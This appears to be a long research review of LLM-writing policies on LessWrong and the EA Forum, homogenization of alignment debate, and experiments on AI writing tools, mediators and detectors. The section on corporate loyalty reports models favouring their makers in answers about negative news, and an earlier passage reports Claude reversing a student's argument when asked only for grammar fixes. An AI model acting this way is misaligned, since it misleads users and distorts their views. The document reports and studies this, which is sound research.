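In March 2026, LessWrong replaced its earlier rule on LLM writing and announced the change in a post titled *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* "LLM output" now includes text written by a model, even if a person then edited it, and human text that a model substantially revised. Authors must put it in a block that names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. The site now automatically rejects established users' posts that score above a threshold on its LLM detector, as it already did for new users, and the moderators have lowered that threshold. The new editor lets an AI agent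 edit a draft directly if the author shares a link with the agent.

Light editing is exempt. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said this covers changing a few scattered sentences but not rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

The EA Forum at first asked authors to disclose LLM writing. Some who had used an LLM only for research added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. On 3 July 2026, the forum replaced these disclosures with automatic labels based on Pangram's detector (EA Forum, 2026, *LLM-use policy*). The moderators had already been using the detector internally and called it remarkably accurate, but gave no figures.

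| | LessWrong, since March 2026 | EA Forum, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text an LLM drafted | Only in marked blocks or sections | Allowed, with a label such as "Mostly AI-written" |
| Light LLM editing | Exempt | Often no label |
| An LLM's arguments in the author's own words | Exempt | No label |
| Main sanction | Automatic rejection of unmarked LLM text | Moderators move poor posts off the front page |

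Neither forum seems to have changed its policy since. LessWrong's old policy page still directed readers to the March rules in August 2026, and the EA Forum still had its July policy in early November.

The third row of the table matters most for homogenization. A member who takes every argument from a model but rewords it breaks no rule on either forum, while one who has a model rewrite their own original objections may have to put the text in a block or have it labeled. Gusev's study of peer review pointed to the same gap. One LessWrong commenter said they cared far more about which facts and arguments came from an LLM than about who wrote the sentences.

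### The testimony argument

The rules make more sense as an attempt to protect what readers learn about an author from a post. The main argument behind LessWrong's policy comes from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), which says that people read one another's posts partly to learn about the mind behind the words, including what the author believes, why, and how far to trust them. It argues that LLM text, at least in 2025, had no such mind behind it, so nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

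A person who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it. Readers can ask for an example, a definition, or the alternatives the author rejected, and they can watch the author's view change over several posts. An author who has posted a model's sentence may be unable to answer readers' questions about it.

TsviBT also wants readers to be able to trace claims to their source. David might want to ostracize Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their accusations from Eve, David has only one witness. Similarly, two forum members who let the same model supply an objection will look like two independent critics. TsviBT adds that LLM text is "more correlated with what's already out there, by construction". The results of *Argument Collapse* fit that claim, but TsviBT's essay contains no measurements.

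The premise that LLMs have no mind worth hearing from is disputable and may become harder to defend as models improve. LessWrong's moderators don't depend on it, because they consider it enough that someone or something other than the named author produced the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author may reread the sentence and find that they aren't confident of it. The edited essay on self-driving cars, in which Claude reversed a student's comparison, shows how this could happen even when someone asks only for better grammar.

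The argument has less force where readers can check the content. One reply to TsviBT describes a model that writes a mathematical proof, has proof-checking software confirm it, and then translates it into ordinary language. Readers don't need to know what the person who posted the proof believes. The same is partly true of an experiment with public code and data. Testimony matters more when an author reports an intuition, a degree of confidence, or an argument that no one can yet test.

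### Popular posts with substantial LLM help

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. In LessWrong's discussion of the new rules, he listed four of his popular posts that had substantial LLM help. As he read the policy, he would have had to label them as LLM content, and he said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere instead.

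The moderators replied that all four posts were fine. Habryka had not been thinking of transcription when he considered the policy, and thought light editing of dictated text was acceptable. Another moderator reported that the site's detector scored each post 0.0. The scores may be low because most of the phrasing was Nanda's, as he says, or because the detector missed the model's contribution. Either way, an author who followed the published definition could reach a different conclusion from the moderators enforcing it.

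Nanda suggested another standard, that an author should stand by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but did not trust authors to apply it. Established members with high karma also misjudged their own posts too often, though less often than new users. The moderator offered to check heavily edited posts before publication for authors who wanted to do without the blocks.

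Another author's experience of overrating a fluent draft gives this distrust some support, though it is only one case. He dictated a long series of posts and had Claude clean them up. Two-thirds of the way through, he said the result was no worse than his normal writing, but he later found the transcripts "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence by hand. By his account, his dictation had left out explanations that other readers would need, and Claude had not distorted anything. He had not noticed the gaps because he already understood the ideas.

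TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens as an author changes more of the model's text. The disagreement with Nanda is therefore largely about whether authors can tell which sentences in a fluent draft they would defend. So far, both sides have answered this factual question from experience.

The moderators also disagreed among themselves. One was more worried than Habryka about what LLM text would do to the site's culture, for a different reason. In this moderator's view, posting a statement implies that it is interesting and adds to a wider conversation, even if it isn't the author's own opinion, and LLM text weakens that implied promise. The moderator thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they gave LLMs a significant part in their writing, and wanted LLM blocks to look like quotations. Habryka wanted the blocks unobtrusive so that authors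 would be willing to use them. Several readers then couldn't see where the LLM block in the announcement ended, and one nearly complained that the announcement had broken its own rule.

### For and against drafting with a model

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Justis Mills (2026) argues as an editor against drafting with LLMs. Someone struggling with a muddled draft has to sort out the idea before they can write it clearly, but a model turns a vague idea into clear prose straight away. If the writer then asks the model to find weaknesses, it may invent some, and the writer adds caveats to address them. The resulting post has sources and qualifications, but its main idea hasn't been thought through. Mills is much quicker to stop reading a text that seems to come from an LLM than one with typos or broken English.

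Mills also describes being tempted to use a good-looking abstract that Claude wrote for an academic paper he was editing. He decided to write his own from scratch, and while doing so he noticed that Claude's version included unnecessary material and emphasized unimportant points, which he had missed when he skimmed it. He then asked Claude to check his abstract and accepted one of its two suggestions.

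One reader objected that the belief that LLM prose is easy to recognize tends to reinforce itself, because people who hold it count the clumsy examples as evidence and mistake the good ones for human writing. Mills accepted the point but kept his advice, because people who write badly with an LLM don't know that they do. Another reader argued that the advice doesn't apply to most scientists, who write English as a second language. Journals won't accept broken English, the reader said, and an LLM saves these scientists from having to ask a native speaker for help.

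*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak and Claude, 2026) is a reply to Mills that Łukasz Stafiniak wrote with Claude. It mainly argues that the alternative to writing an article with an LLM is usually not writing it at all. Stafiniak has a full-time job, and his philosophical ideas had stayed in notebooks for years. With Claude, he was producing about one article a day.

They also concede much to the other side. They think Mills's worry about vague ideas in clear prose was right in 2023 but is no longer the deepest problem. Current models can develop an author's thesis into a coherent picture, with arguments and citations, that drifts towards what the author would like to be true. Some supporting arguments in their articles come from Claude, and Stafiniak keeps them because they are interesting, even where he would not have written them himself. TsviBT's readers want to avoid this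 uncertainty about which arguments are the author's own. For example, the reply says that a friend raised an objection after reading a draft, but Stafiniak adds in brackets that Claude had jumped to conclusions, because the friend had not seen the article.

The strongest published defence of co-written text is that its ideas can be worth reading as conjectures if the author is open about how they came about, not that the text is testimony. That seems right for exploratory philosophy and is a good argument for labelling such text. It is a weaker argument for unmarked drafting on a forum where readers use a post to decide how much weight to give the author's judgment.

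### What moderators and readers report

LessWrong's moderators see far more LLM text than its readers do. One moderator wrote of receiving about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and spending 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting them. At that rate, moderators would reject about 340 posts in February. Another member counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026. The two counts may not cover the same period, but they suggest that moderators were rejecting LLM posts on a scale comparable to all the posts they accepted. The counts do not show how much LLM text was accepted, or whether it repeated what others had written.

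The EA Forum lets more of this text through. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* (2026), a daily reader complains of perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by new accounts and with a single upvote, and says most of the long ones are AI-generated. The reader wants to find and encourage real newcomers but says AI posts are drowning them out. The automatic labels had not solved this because they didn't appear on the page that lists all posts.

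If the complaint is accurate, generated posts could make a forum less varied even if nobody reads them. Newcomers are more likely than regulars to bring an unfamiliar view, and they have no reputation to set them apart from a bot. But stricter rules can also keep people out. A member of at least six years, who works over 60 hours a week, replied that writing with Claude or ChatGPT was often the only way to share an idea, and that hostility to AI text had put them off posting. The head of the team that runs the forum cited a good post that two authors had dictated to an LLM, and said there might be no clear rule to separate such posts from the bad ones.

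There is also one prominent case of errors in LLM-assisted research. LessWrong's moderators had curated, or specially promoted, a post about solar storms. A reader hesitated, for fear of being wrong or starting a pile-on, before questioning whether it was basically correct. Another member later showed it to an expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the post then accepted that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought that its core thesis was fine and that most complaints about the use of LLMs were beside the point.

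This case shows that moderators can endorse a post before anyone with the right expertise has checked it. It does not show that an LLM made the post worse, because people could make the same mistakes with a search engine. The March policy would not have caught the post on these grounds either, because it exempts facts that an author finds with an LLM and writes up personally.

### A small field with few ways to check

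Most of these problems could arise on any forum, but alignment research is unusually exposed. Few people work on any one question in it, so a rare objection may depend on a handful of them. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain objection. In a field of 1,000, someone almost certainly will. Among 30 specialists, the chance is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

If everyone's assistant steers them towards more familiar objections and halves each person's chance, the large field still finds the objection 99% of the time. For the 30 specialists, the chance falls to 14%. (The numbers are illustrations.)

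Many of the field's claims are also hard to check. Programmers can run code and readers can look up citations, but no experiment can yet settle whether a system much more capable than people would stay under human control. Researchers therefore rely heavily on arguments and one another's judgment, so it would do more harm if they agreed because they used the same language models.

### What models answer about AI risk

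In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) measured how far models agree on one of the field's central questions. He asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A 2023 survey had put the same question to AI researchers.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 LLMs |
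|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The comparison flatters the researchers' variety a little, since each of them answered once while Kauk averaged five answers from each model. His reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about

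4.6 × √(0.85 / 0.54) ≈ 5.8 points,

which is still only a quarter of the human figure. Newer models also agreed more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released later.

The models' answers also mostly agreed on the cause. Kauk offered four choices, and 88% of answers were the difficulty of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Another 10% were competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. Almost none were accidents within organizations or deliberate misuse. Kauk had no human answers to this question for comparison.

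About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An average can still be a reasonable estimate, and 10% lies between the researchers' median and their mean. But if ten forum members ask ten different models, even from different companies, and each posts an estimate near 10%, readers may conclude that ten people have thought about the question and agree.

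Kauk used one English prompt that asked for a number, so the study doesn't show what a model would do to a draft whose author thinks the risk is 1% or 60%. An author with a firm view would presumably keep their number, but the supporting reasons and tone could still move towards the model's usual position, as they did in some of the essays on self-driving cars.

### Assistants from companies in the debate

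Forum members also argue about whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others are developing AI responsibly, and many use those companies' models to help write their posts. In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models' answers are more favourable to the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was.

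The main comparison was whether a company's models treated stories about that company more favourably than stories about the others. There was strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 1 means a model always defends its maker and always condemns everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. In one example, after a story about a month-long wait for customer support, Claude told a user not to change anything significant about their relationship with Anthropic.

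A bias of this size would be hard to notice in one conversation, and Finke and Casper needed a large statistical test to find it. They can't say whether the companies intended it. They also didn't ask models to edit writing, so we don't know whether Claude would soften a post about Anthropic's safety record. An author can guard against that risk fairly easily by using a different company's model for such a post.

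The bias also doesn't seem to extend to the dangers of AI in general. Kauk found that the models' median estimate was twice the researchers', when it should have been low if models played down the risks of their makers' technology. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates than cheap ones.

### Alignment ideas from AI agents

An EA Forum author has described a day of work on an AI safety grant proposal. The participants expected to brainstorm, but the proposal's lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT and turned down new ones because the list was already fixed. By the end of the day, the document was almost identical to ChatGPT's first answer. The EA Forum author says the ideas were about six years out of date and other teams had already worked on them. The project still won funding. The same author reports that proposals in the field are drifting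 more widely towards transparency, accountability, fairness and accuracy.

This is the recollection of one person who was arguing against LLM use and gives no count of proposals. Those topics were also popular before ChatGPT, and funders may prefer them. But the account fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that LLMs' ideas for an automated AI safety project converged on a narrow set. It also suggests that a group can lose variety in a way the experiments on individual writers would miss, since the people in the room had other ideas but the list kept those ideas from being discussed.

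Studies of neighbouring fields give a more mixed picture. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers. Only four received a direction that overlapped with someone else's. They formed two pairs, both working on uncertainty in medical image analysis. That isn't much repetition, but the sample was small, and spreading it across three research areas made overlap less likely.

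*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares agents' ideas with later human papers across several sciences. The agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of their field in the following year, while the human papers covered 36.5%. This measure favours people because human researchers decide where next year's frontier will be, and it may miss good ideas that nobody pursues.

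Of the fields in these studies, the closest to alignment is automated research, which *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers alongside areas such as code generation. LLM agents often chose the same problems as human researchers, and for the same reasons, but far less often proposed the same solutions. In automated research, they worked on the community's tasks and used its methods but combined them differently. Even the group with the widest coverage reached only about half of the task-method combinations found in human work, weighted by how common each combination was.

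So an agent may choose a familiar problem and still propose an approach that people in the field did not take. That would be useful if the approaches were good and varied between agents, but failing to match human papers is not evidence of either.

Forums may soon have to judge more of these proposals. In the debate over the March policy, one LessWrong member objected that labels would stigmatize alignment research by LLMs. A moderator answered that current models couldn't yet do such research at a worthwhile cost. Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported that AI agents had made progress on alignment problems. It compares the agents' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years in the field. The comparison measures benchmark performance, so a model could win by proposing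 the same good method every time.

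## Does it matter how an assistant is built into a discussion?

LessWrong's new editor lets an AI agent change a draft directly. A forum could instead have an assistant suggest replies, comment privately on drafts, post its own public comments, or summarize a debate. These designs reach people at different points in their thinking, so their effects on variety and accuracy could differ greatly. The gains and losses in this table are guesses, and only some have any experimental support.

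| Form | What the person sees, and when | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a post | A full text, perhaps before working out the argument | People post who otherwise would not | The model supplies the argument |
| Suggesting replies | Ready-made answers, just after reading a comment | More people reply | People choose from the same few reactions |
| Private comments | Advice on a text they have already written | Authors fix errors before anyone relies on them | Authors drop unusual claims, or all add the same points |
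| Labelled public comment | The model's criticism, perhaps before forming their own view | Every reader learns of an error | Readers stop looking for other errors |
| Summary or mediation | One text combining many people's views, after they have given them | Newcomers can follow a long debate | One person's objection disappears |

The evidence of a loss is clearest when people use an assistant to draft. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that in Padmakumar and He's experiment, writing with a model made different people's essays more alike in wording and content.

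### Private comments on a finished review

The largest test of private comments took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for AI feedback and left 22,364 as controls (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the system's comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

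Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. But reviewers chose whether to revise, so it is fairer to compare all the reviews selected for feedback with all the controls. In that comparison, the feedback added an average of about 14 words.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These reviews came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the advice they received, whereas reviewers overall followed 17.7%. The revised versions were probably also longer, which can raise ratings by itself. So the advice probably helped those who took it, but the 89% figure doesn't describe its effect on a typical review. Acceptance rates did not change significantly.

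Thakkar and colleagues did not report whether reviews of the same paper became more alike. They designed the system to improve reviewers' existing criticisms without suggesting new ones, which should protect variety, but this distinction was hard to maintain in practice. When one reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method on too few visual tasks, the system offered a more useful example question about adapting the method to object detection or segmentation, and the reviewer copied it word for word. Several reviewers with equally vague complaints could end up with the same question.

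The organizers could check this, because they randomly assigned whole papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. With about 3,850 papers in each group, they could compare critique overlap about as precisely as the ICML organizers could.

Heng Li, a critic of AI reviewing, also thinks journals should consider private feedback on reviews that people submit. ICML offered authors the same kind of help before submissions closed for its 2026 conference, using a Gemini-based system that commented on each section of their drafts. ICML reports that the comments enabled authors to fix theoretical gaps and run new experiments, which would make the papers more accurate if the problems the system found were real.

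### Four tools in small discussions

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues compared several designs in one experiment. They put 680 people in the United States into groups of five for three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The others each had one tool based on GPT-4o: a chat window beside the discussion, conversation starters, feedback on a draft comment, or three ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

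| Tool | Participation, compared with no AI | Perceived quality, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Longer comments, more willingness to join online discussions | Comments less informative, replies less valuable |
| Conversation starters | Longer comments, more equal participation, more replies | Comments less informative, replies less valuable |
| Feedback on drafts | Longer comments | Replies less valuable |
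| Suggested replies | Longer comments, more willingness to join online discussions | Replies slightly more valuable, on weak evidence |

No tool clearly improved both participation and perceived quality, and people gave more "dislike" reactions with every tool. Only about 27 groups used each tool, and people in a group influence one another, so the differences between tools are less certain than the total of 680 participants suggests. The ratings came from the participants themselves, and Møller and colleagues did not test whether comments were more accurate or whether the groups raised a wider range of arguments.

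Feedback on drafts did worse here than at ICLR, although people received it at a similar point. Differences in the tools' instructions may explain part of the gap. ICLR's system checked expert reviews for particular faults and left most criticisms alone, while the discussion tool gave general advice, such as adding a personal anecdote or keeping a balanced tone. Anecdotes about pets are also less likely to need expert editing than criticisms of a proof.

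Of the ready-made replies people chose, 48.6% expressed agreement and 21.4% expressed disagreement. Agreement was more common in discussions about basic income (51.3%) than in those about cats (43.3%). On a research forum, a tool that made agreement this easy could reduce objections. But people may also mostly agree when they write their own replies, so these percentages do not show that the tool made anyone more agreeable.

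### Changing the tone of a message

A narrower tool offers to reword what someone is about to send. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 regularly showed one person three alternatives to their message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to hold a different view, and one only made the message more polite. The sender could use or edit any of these, or keep the original.

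Senders accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the tool did, and became more willing to respect political opponents. The tool had no detectable effect on participants' views about gun laws. Its benefits had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later.

The rewording did not change which topics people discussed, such as background checks or school safety. This test is coarse because a message can stay on the same topic while making a weaker claim. The study measured quality mainly by whether people felt respected and understood. A restatement usually shows that the other person has listened, but it is weaker evidence of listening when GPT-3 wrote it.

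Later work supports the idea that tone affects the replies people get. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) used an LLM to vary the tone, justification and willingness to compromise in political messages. Together, these qualities made a high-quality reply roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely, again without changing political attitudes. The researchers controlled the messages and nobody had to decide whether to accept a suggestion, so the study did not replicate the chat tool.

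### Writing first or consulting first

Writers who start with the model may never find out what they would have thought without it. *Timing Matters* (2025) asked 60 people to list reasons supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others first had to write at least three ideas of their own.

The people who wrote first had ideas less similar to the model's suggestions (0.648 compared with 0.899). They also listed marginally more ideas and took about two minutes longer. The variety within each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups.

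The difference in similarity is less impressive than it looks. At least three of the ideas in one group existed before the model suggested anything, so some independence was built into the task. The score also depends on how many suggestions a person requested. For an idea whose similarities to k suggestions are s₁ to sₖ, it is

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²).

An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6. With eight such suggestions, it scores 0.85, although it is no closer to any of them. If people who started with the model asked it for more ideas, the larger number of suggestions alone would raise their score.

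*Timing Matters* measured variety only within each list, but for a community the important comparison is between different people's lists. Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment did compare different people, and their metaphors stayed varied when participants thought of their own first. But the experiment changed both what the model supplied and when it did so, so it can't isolate the effect of timing.

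An assistant used before a discussion can also ask questions instead of supplying arguments. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

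The groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which measures how well people justify their claims, respect others and seek agreement. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the written-question groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot group would outscore a random video group about 59% of the time.

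The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it may have given higher scores to ways of arguing that it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments. A bigger problem for research is that trying to build consensus raises the index score, but being right or raising an unusual objection does not.

People who used the chatbot also tended to change their opinions during that private conversation, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. If everyone on a forum talked to the same chatbot before commenting, it could influence them all before they heard from each other. The researchers told their chatbot to stay neutral, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

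In the experiment on standardized testing, reading the model's arguments before writing changed opinions less than seeing suggestions while writing, so early help is not always worse than late help.

### A public comment that everyone reads

AAAI-26 gave each paper a labelled AI review, and a forum could put a similar comment under each post. One such comment would add little repetition, but hundreds of people might read it before writing their own. *Timing Matters* cites Kohn and Smith's finding that seeing other people's ideas while brainstorming made ideas less varied. It also cites research in which early examples improved creativity, so an early AI comment could help or hurt the discussion.

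A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose three readers each have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, and an AI reviewer has a 50% chance. The readers find the flaw 78% of the time without the AI comment. If the comment doesn't affect how hard they look, someone finds it

1 − 0.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 89%

of the time. But if readers trust the comment and halve their own effort, so that each has only a 20% chance, the figure falls to

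1 − 0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 74%,

which is worse than having no AI comment at all. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how readers react. A forum could avoid the problem by hiding the comment until a few people had replied, at the cost of leaving an obvious error uncorrected for longer.

### How a mediator keeps or drops a minority view

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group first write their opinions privately. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks the statements that the group sees. Members rank these, criticize the winner and choose between revised versions.

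Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They thought the AI presented the majority's position better, but saw no significant difference in how it presented the minority's. Group members' opinions also moved closer together. The same team replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly.

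The round of criticism seems to protect minority opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later discussion of the results, reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many members held them. After members wrote criticisms, the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. The researchers measured this with embeddings, which can show that a statement resembles someone's opinion but not that it represents the opinion correctly.

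A minority view can still disappear at several stages. The first model may not write any statement that includes it. The second may misjudge what the view's supporters would accept, which is more likely if they write in non-standard English. The vote can then go against them. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the machine's voting rule favours majorities, so its fairness to minorities holds only on average. If a model wrote 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, a slight majority preference for the insult would make it win.

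Chooi and colleagues propose a veto that lets larger groups block more statements. A fraction t of the participants can block a statement if they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − t of the possible statements to it. For example, 30% of the participants could block a statement if they agreed that more than 70% of the alternatives were better. One dissenter among ten could block only a statement they ranked in roughly the worst tenth. The veto protects people from the statements they most dislike, but it doesn't guarantee that their objection will appear.

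Ordinary summaries lack this protection. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority views. Another model scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), so the finding is more reliable as a general warning than as a ranking of the LLMs.

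Larger groups make the problem harder. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement acceptable to thousands of people may be bland, and suggest combining views in stages, starting with tables of ten. But if 100 of 1,000 people share an objection, with one of them at each table, and every table's statement leaves out its lone dissenter, the objection will never reach the later stages.

Even a statement that includes everyone's views can mislead readers. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) points out that blending minority concerns into a single collective voice can hide the disagreement. It recommends testing statements that list the points in dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a more basic objection to Volpe, that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

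These objections matter more in research than in politics. If nine readers accept a proof and the tenth finds a mistake in step four, most of them would probably endorse a statement that the proof is promising but some concerns remain. A useful summary would include the mistake in step four. For a research forum, a list of unresolved objections with links to the people who raised them therefore looks safer than a statement of common ground, although no experiment described here has compared the two.

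An AI mediator may also put some people off. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it. They were judging the idea and had not seen what an AI mediator would write.

### What experiments have compared

An assistant's design clearly affects how people take part in a discussion and how they feel about it. Møller and colleagues compared four tools directly, and Li and colleagues showed that a chatbot's questions had more effect than similar questions on a page. There is also direct evidence that people's ideas overlap less with the model's when they write first, though the experiment's design caused some of that reduction.

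It is still conjecture that private AI comments preserve more variety than AI drafting does, or that a public AI comment makes readers less careful. The studies of each form used different people, tasks and measures, so the forms can't be ranked by comparing their results. None tested whether a group of researchers found more of the errors in a piece of work.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could fill part of this gap. For each paper, the organizers randomly assign participating reviewers to work without AI, with an open-ended LLM chat, or with a more structured one. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing what help each reviewer had. The organizers also log every exchange with the model, so they could trace whether a criticism shared by two reviewers came from the reviewers or from the assistant.

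## How could an alignment forum measure the effect of writing assistants?

A forum such as LessWrong already stores its posts, comments, votes and edits. To use these records to measure how writing assistants affect discussion, it needs a metric that tracks what people argue rather than how they phrase it. It also needs a comparison in which only the use of an assistant could explain any difference.

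### What to count

Embedding similarity is the easiest measure to compute, but it mixes style with content and did not detect the jump in critique overlap at ICLR in 2027. Lists of words that LLMs use unusually often show only how much people use assistants, and they go out of date. Judging by Bekkerman and colleagues' figures for "delve", assistant use would have seemed to be disappearing in 2025, when it was still growing.

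Karma is also a poor guide, because voters may favour common arguments, as automated evaluators trained on human preferences do. Voters may also reward length. Kim, Deng and colleagues found that area chairs at ICML 2026 gave longer reviews higher ratings, with each extra 1,000 characters associated with a 0.2-point increase on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

The number of distinct objections in a thread is closer to what matters. Critique overlap doesn't carry over directly from peer review, because reviewers usually write before they see each other's reports, while forum members read the comments above their own. Someone who finds their objection already posted will probably upvote it instead of repeating it, so public comments could show almost no overlap even if every reader had thought of the same objection. A forum can count the distinct objections in each thread, or ask readers for their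 objections before they see anyone else's.

### Checking the model that does the counting

Thousands of comments are too many to read by hand, so an LLM would have to list the objections and decide which ones match. The count depends on how finely the model divides a comment. In one of Gusev's tests, the model listed three more problems per review than the human labellers had. If a forum switched models halfway through a study, the measured variety of objections could therefore change even if the comments were as varied as before.

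People should check the matches too, and a forum should ask them only whether two arguments substantially overlap. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues had two annotators rate the overlap between pairs of arguments on a four-level scale. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.61. It rose to 0.80 when the only question was whether the arguments substantially overlapped. The LLM judge's agreement with each annotator was below 70% on the four-level scale and 93% on the simpler question.

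The forum should have people check a sample with many more likely matches than a random one would contain. The analysis can then correct for the oversampling. In Gusev's validation data, a majority of three LLMs matched only about 1% of 141,426 pairs of criticisms, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one match. The sample should also include some pairs that every model rejected. If 0.5% of the rejected pairs were really matches, the models would have missed about 700, about half as many as the 1,464 they found.

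Using several models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine LLM judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for effective independent judges, they counted as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes a similar problem with company filings. If people had checked only the filings on which four LLM systems disagreed, they would have left about 89% unread, including every filing on which all four made the same mistake.

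The matching model may also treat assisted and unassisted text differently. For every 100 matches found by a majority of the three other LLMs, Gusev's main model found 101 in papers with several LLM-flagged reviews but only 87 in papers with none. This bias would exaggerate any difference between assisted and unassisted threads. Gusev found no such bias when comparing reviews of the same paper, though that check included only 70 matches between unflagged reviews. A forum can test for the problem by having an LLM polish some comments without changing their points, then checking whether the number of matches changes.

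### What detectors can and cannot tell

Researchers also have to know who used an assistant and for what. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews. The study started with human reviews from 2017 or earlier. LLMs then polished these reviews, expanded their main points into new reviews, or reviewed the same papers from scratch.

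The table shows how often two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled each kind of text as AI-written. It also includes results from Gusev's newer tests of MELD and GigaCheck. Those tests used different texts, so comparisons between the two studies are rough.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | MELD | GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human review polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% | 39.5% | 7.7% |
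| LLM review based on a person's points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 99.2% | 92.1% |
| LLM review based only on the paper | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% | 65.6% |

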